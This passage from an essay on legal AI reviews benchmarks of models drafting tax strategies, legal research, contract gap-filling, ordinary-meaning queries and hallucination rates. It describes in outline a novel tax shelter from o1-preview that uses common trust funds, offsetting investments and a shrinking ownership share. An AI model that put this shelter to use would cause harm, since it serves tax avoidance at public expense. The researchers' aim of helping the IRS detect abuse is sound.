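| o3 | 35 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 14 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 11 of 36 |

A tax lawyer would have rejected every broken strategy on both questions. The three zeros in the last column are not much of an achievement, because the authors kept rewriting the broken strategies until those three models no longer labeled any of them correct. Earlier versions had gaps, which the models filled with invented facts that would make the strategy work. The "viable" results for broken strategies are more informative, but they probably make the models look better than they are, since the rewriting had removed many of those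 gaps.

In the second task, the model had to supply one step that had been removed from a strategy. The best results were full marks on slightly over half of 144 steps. o3 graded all the answers, including its own. The authors had found that this kind of grading agreed closely with a human's, but they had tested it with o1 as the grader.

The third task was to write a whole strategy, given only the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors tested two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5, and an expert graded the results. Of o1-preview's 36 strategies, 11 got full marks, compared with seven of Claude 3.5's. Newer models also graded a sample of the strategies, but their grades matched the expert's poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave a zero and graded higher than the expert on half the sample. Overall, Blair-Stanek and his co-authors judged the models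 "generally mediocre but with occasional flashes of brilliance".

The most impressive output was a tax strategy from o1-preview that the authors believe is new. A common trust fund, which pools several parties' money, holds two investments set up so that one gains what the other loses. The fund realises the loss while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. Other parties then add money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share before the fund realises the gain. The taxpayer ends up with most of the loss for tax purposes and little of the gain.

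The prompt given to o1-preview contained the law, background and goals of an older shelter that also used common trust funds and offsetting investments. The IRS's *Common Trust Fund Straddle Tax Shelter* (2003) had warned taxpayers that the tax benefits of that shelter were not allowable. The authors searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources for the new version and found nothing. They also published the prompt, the answer and a comparison with the closest known strategy. A private memo could still describe the same idea, but they think it unlikely that o1-preview had seen one, because advisers guard such plans closely. There is good evidence that the model combined familiar parts in a way nobody had published, which is also how the authors say human advisers create new strategies.

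The study describes the strategy as working, and the expert gave it full marks, but only for working under the authorities in the prompt. In their November 2025 article, excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Blair-Stanek and his co-authors call it "probably a loser in court" and likely reportable under existing rules, so that it "seems to pose little danger to the Treasury". They still call it a "wake-up call" about the risk AI poses to tax revenue. The concern is reasonable even if this strategy would fail, because the model needed only the text of the law, without IRS data or a tax code translated into a program.

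### Ideas for experts to check

Blair-Stanek and his co-authors want near-perfect scores before lawyers rely on a model to look up testimony, yet they see great potential in a model that fails to produce a workable tax strategy two times out of three. These views are compatible because a wrong citation may go straight into a brief, while a bad tax strategy goes first to a tax lawyer, who rejects it. They required this review in their 2022 proposal, and they preferred false alarms to missed strategies because lawyers are better at rejecting bad plans than at foreseeing good ones.

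The later study suggests that review would be harder than the proposal implied. It reports that grading 72 strategies was exceptionally expensive, and many tax experts charge over $1,000 an hour. A full Shelter Check would produce far more candidates, so another model would have to filter them first. If that filter wrongly passed a third of bad strategies, as o3 did with the broken ones, checking one new ruling against 100,000 authorities could leave more than 30,000 false alarms. The real number would probably be much lower, because most pairs of rules are unrelated and the broken strategies were designed to resemble real ones. Even so, better filtering may matter more to the IRS than more inventive models.

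Tax advisers also have lawyers to check ideas, and they can use weaker strategies, because one that would lose in court may still save money if the IRS never audits it. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors have tried to give the government an advantage by sharing all 36 strategies with IRS researchers and publishing only five. They offer the rest to other researchers who agree to use them against tax abuse.

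Their reporting proposal, however, covers only AI tools that the general public cannot use, and o1-preview was a public model. An adviser who used it to find the same strategy would not have had to report the strategy under the proposed rule, although existing rules would probably have required it. But without the exemption for public tools, anyone who asked a chatbot for help with routine tax planning might have to file a report.

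## More optimistic claims about legal AI, and where they conflict with his

Several researchers, a federal judge and a Microsoft executive are more hopeful than Blair-Stanek about what language models can do for lawyers. Some of their evidence is strong, and some is newer than his. But much of it concerns different tasks, so it contradicts his less often than it seems to.

### The optimists' case

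One hopeful argument is that the models keep improving. *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (Nay, Karamardian and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on tax law, chosen partly because a program could check thousands of answers. Each new model did better than the last, and worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-4 considerably. The paper concluded that models could be highly accurate with good prompts and the right legal texts, but were not yet as good as an expert tax lawyer. Blair-Stanek and his co-authors reached a similar view of GPT-4 that year. Scores on SARA have kept rising since, although newer models may have partly memorized its answers.

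By 2025 some AI products were outscoring practising lawyers on legal research questions. *VLAIR* (2025), by Vals, a company that tests AI systems, compared ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions collected from large law firms. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who wrote them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the mark, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, ChatGPT scored 80%, as did the specialist products on average.

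The AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions. Their average lead on the questions where they did better was 31 points, compared with nine for the lawyers. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, especially where the work needed context, judgment or a comparison of several jurisdictions' laws. They also received fewer zeros. Vals suspects that the lawyers lost marks by writing short answers that omitted parts of the firms' model answers, so some of the gap may reflect the marking scheme more than mistakes about the law. The choice of products may also make AI look better. Companies could withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals study chose not to join this one. At least one participant is also a Vals customer.

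Law professors were even more impressed. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, a 2026 Stanford-led study by Stone, Salinas and colleagues, 16 professors who taught contracts from the same book wrote 40 questions that students might ask after class. They answered one another's questions, then compared pairs of anonymous answers, one from a colleague and one from an AI model. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of 2,918 comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to teaching, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. In judging harm, they considered whether an answer might mislead or confuse a student.

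Julian Nyarko, who led the study, explains in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, however, that the researchers asked the professors to do no background research, to imitate a quick conversation in office hours. Length and layout explained only part of the AI answers' advantage. Nyarko thought the answers won largely because they were more complete and covered more exceptions. Professors with time for research might have covered those exceptions too. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Nyarko declines to recommend "wholesale adoption" of AI tutors, though he thinks blanket skepticism may be equally unjustified.

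In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested legal judgment using questions with right answers. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice as often as chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%. When the researchers rewrote other terms in the contracts, the models' predictions moved in the direction the new wording implied, so the models were not just reproducing standard deals. But they were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal and right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual, though this was still better than any group of people managed. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts treat such predictions as evidence that the parties can dispute.

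Judge Kevin Newsom, who sits on a federal appeals court, proposes a more modest use for models, which he argues might indicate how people ordinarily use a word because they learn from text ranging from novels to comment threads. In a 2024 case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, he found the dictionaries inconclusive and consulted ChatGPT. At a panel described by Harvard Law School, he opposed letting a model answer the question the court has to decide. He was comfortable with lawyers filing AI-written briefs if they disclosed it, since "we're going check the cites anyway".

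The boldest claim is a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI. In February 2026 he told Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times, that AI would perform most professional tasks at a human level, and gave lawyers as his first example. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him as predicting that most such tasks would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means by August 2027 at the latest. TechSpot reproduces the newspaper's post about the interview, dated February 12. In June Suleyman said he had meant tasks, not whole jobs. Neowin's *Microsoft AI boss no longer believes that AI will replace human workers* treats this as a retraction, but his original words were already about tasks, so the forecast is unchanged.

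Suleyman based his forecast on growing computing power, without citing a test of legal work, and his employer, Microsoft, sells AI tools to offices. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, contrasts the forecast with a 2025 Thomson Reuters report that found only marginal productivity gains among lawyers and accountants. Blair-Stanek has published no competing timetable. His results describe particular models on particular dates, so Suleyman could accept all of them and still expect the next models to do the work.

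### Good answers and careful reading

Much of the early excitement about legal AI came from how well models did on exams. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) objected that "it is not a lawyer's job to answer bar exam questions all day". Models now also write essays that pass law school exams, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers. This objection to exams applies less to Vals, because law firms chose its questions to resemble everyday work.

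Even so, Vals and the Stanford-led team tested whether models could explain the law, while *BLT* tests whether they can find the text at a given line or subsection of a document. A new paralegal can usually find line 7 of a transcript long before she can explain contract law to a student, but a model that explains contract law well may still quote line 6 when asked for line 7.

The professors' preferences also don't measure how many errors there were. A wrong subsection number might do little harm in office hours, where the student needs to understand the idea, but it matters more in a motion. Nyarko says that in another of his lab's projects, experts' choices between two pieces of legal work were a better measure of quality than a scoring checklist. That makes sense for drafting a contract, since even experts disagree about what makes one good, but less sense for a page-and-line citation,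 which is either right or wrong.

Stone and colleagues suggest extending their study to new models by using another model as the judge, which could be risky where accuracy matters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded AI answers to a Polish legal exam far more generously than the human examiners did, mainly because it overrated the answers' logic and use of legal provisions. GPT-4o is old, and newer models may grade better, but a lenient AI grader could easily miss the mistakes that worry Blair-Stanek.

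A newer test, from *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), is closer to *BLT*. The models' citation accuracy peaked at 70.3% even when the prompt contained the right provision. The scoring was also lenient, since it checked only the article number, although 69% of the correct citations specified a subdivision too. The strongest models might do better, particularly in English. Still, the result shows that giving a model the right law doesn't guarantee the right citation, so a firm impressed by Vals' results would still have reason to test its system on its own documents.

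### Newer models and special training

Nobody appears to have repeated *BLT* or the instability test on current models, based on searches for papers published since September 2025. The instability test cannot be repeated exactly on many of them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, notes that OpenAI's service rejects a direct request to a reasoning model if the request sets a temperature. Researchers would have to accept whatever randomness the company allows, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did with o1.

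The indirect evidence gives some support to optimists who expect general progress to make training models on legal text unnecessary. In *NitiBench+*, the Thai law test, using stronger underlying models and letting them search current law improved results much more than training on Thai or legal text did. The general model Qwen3-8B and four Thai models of the same size all scored within 0.9 points of one another.

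Training a model on one narrow task can still help a great deal. *LAMUS* (2026) tested models on classifying the arguments in US court opinions, and fine-tuned models took the top four places, with accuracy between 80% and 85%. Worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy for most models, in one small model's case from 65% to 46%. *BLT* also fine-tuned its model on the exact task used to test it, so the model's near-perfect scores are compatible with the Thai results. Neither study shows whether the best current models would need such training to read a transcript reliably.

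Older models sometimes ignored an amended statute in the prompt and recited the original, a problem in *BLT* that newer models may have overcome. The strongest models in *NitiBench+* based their answers on the text they received, which may expose lawyers to a different problem if they supply the wrong version. When a case depended on law that had since changed, supplying the text in force at the time instead of today's text raised scores by up to 0.45 points for amended law and 1.35 for repealed law. For comparison, the best open-weight model scored 5.75 when given the sections the court had used.

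On the questions where the wrong version of the law lowered scores by 0.45 points, measured citation accuracy changed by only 0.04, so a lawyer who checked only the section numbers would have noticed almost nothing. OpenAI's tax demonstration had a similar problem: GPT-4 faithfully applied outdated tax rates. Better models won't fix this unless they also find the right version of the law themselves.

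### Inconsistent models and divided judges

Newsom's proposal works only if a model's answer reflects how people use a word rather than how the judge phrased the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this with insurance disputes in *Not ready for the bench*, the full version of which is *Prompting from the bench*. They put 138 disputes to 15 models, wording each one nine ways. One wording asked whether John was covered, "yes or no". Others reversed the options, or asked whether the model disagreed that he was covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once.

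That figure makes the models look worse than they would in ordinary use. Some of the wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too, and most of the models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. The study also measures something different from the instability test, in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme kept the wording identical, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

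Newer models may answer more consistently and still be poor guides to ordinary meaning. Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' answers with those of about 30 people per dispute on average. With the best wording and a cut-off set using the human answers, GPT-4 predicted the majority view 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. In one dispute, Belinda fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people agreed. *Prompting from the bench* also describes a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 was fairly steady across wordings when it used reasoning but still matched people poorly.

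Optimists can reply that judges are imperfect guides too. Martínez, whose study *Prompting from the bench* discusses, found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from real cases, and argued that models could track public opinion at least as well as the court. Purushothama's team thinks a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time. The two sides largely accept the same numbers but judge them by different standards. Martínez's standard is better for Newsom's purpose, because without a model the judge would rely on a dictionary and his own intuition. But a model, unlike a judge's intuition, lets a lawyer rephrase a question until the answer is helpful.

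Human legal experts disagree. According to *SoK*, 17 law professors in the US marked an identical set of essays with no scoring guide, and any one professor's grades matched the others' only moderately, at 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Models can be more uniform than people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same Thai bar exam answers. Where the grading rules didn't settle a question, the examiners split between two reasonable readings, but 22 of the models came out at or near the majority's reading. That makes grades more predictable, but it could also make a reasonable minority view disappear. The judges in the 500 cases used in the instability test published their disagreements as dissents, and a court that relied on one model would lose that record.

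In Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiments, differently trained models, prompted in various ways, kept giving the same answer, unlike the models in the instability study. But Arbel and Hoffman asked about terms the parties had actually agreed, with clues in the rest of the document, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately chose disputes that had divided judges. The two findings can both be right if models are consistent when the text clearly supports one answer and erratic when it doesn't. Unfortunately, a judge is most likely to want help with a close question, as Newsom did when dictionaries didn't resolve his.

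Some researchers already query models repeatedly. Vals put each question to each product at least three times to reduce variation. At the Harvard panel, Carissa Chen described more than 800,000 queries to commercial models, whose answers changed over time and even when an irrelevant sentence about the color red was added. But she suggested, according to Harvard Law School, that when many models agree across many prompts, a word's ordinary meaning may be clear. This use of AI is consistent with Blair-Stanek's warnings.

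### The cost of checking

Courts can check citations, as Newsom says, but checking takes work. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. These tools search a database of legal documents before they answer, a method that one Thomson Reuters executive had said reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". The researchers counted a hallucination whenever an answer contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The best of them, Lexis+ AI, answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately.

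In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied an abortion standard from *Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error. The rates may not match those in everyday use, because some of the questions contained a false premise to see whether the tool would correct it.

The results aren't comparable with Vals' accuracy scores of around 80%, though they seem to conflict. Vals tested different products with different questions, and neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Its scores are also averages that include partial credit, so 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. The legal research tools may well have improved since Magesh's team tested them, but we can't tell by how much from Vals' results.

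Whether a lawyer saves time by using a model and checking its answer depends on the task. Suppose she would need time D to do the work herself and time C to check the answer, and there is a probability p that the answer is bad enough that she has to redo the work. Using the model then takes C + pD on average, ignoring the time spent writing the prompt. This is less than D only if C < (1 − p)D. If one answer in five has to be redone, the check must take less than 80% of the time the work would have taken. A deposition citation easily meets this condition, because finding a passage in 120 pages is slow and looking up one line is quick. Using the model often saves no time when the task is to find every case that might hurt the client, because the lawyer has to repeat much of the search to be sure the model has missed nothing.

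The optimists' own experience suggests that checking AI answers can take a lot of time. Vals gave its graders reference answers because grading would have been much slower if they had to research the right answers themselves. A lawyer with a new question has no reference answer. Nyarko gave his contracts students an AI tutor in 2024, but he had to monitor every conversation and correct its mistakes, which he says were not that rare. He told Stanford Law School that this was "not scalable". He began the study with the 16 professors to find out whether he could stop monitoring. Its results make a good case for stopping when a student asks a short question about contracts, but the stakes are higher in a court filing.

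Checking also cannot catch every problem. The conflicting answers that an expert reviewed for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme were all soundly argued, so a careful reviewer could have approved an answer for either side.

Lord Sales, the deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, expects AI to leave a smaller and better-trained group of lawyers and judges to supervise it. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that Lord Sales wants future lawyers to train without AI so that they can supervise it. If he is right, checking AI's answers requires years of training as well as the minutes spent on each one.
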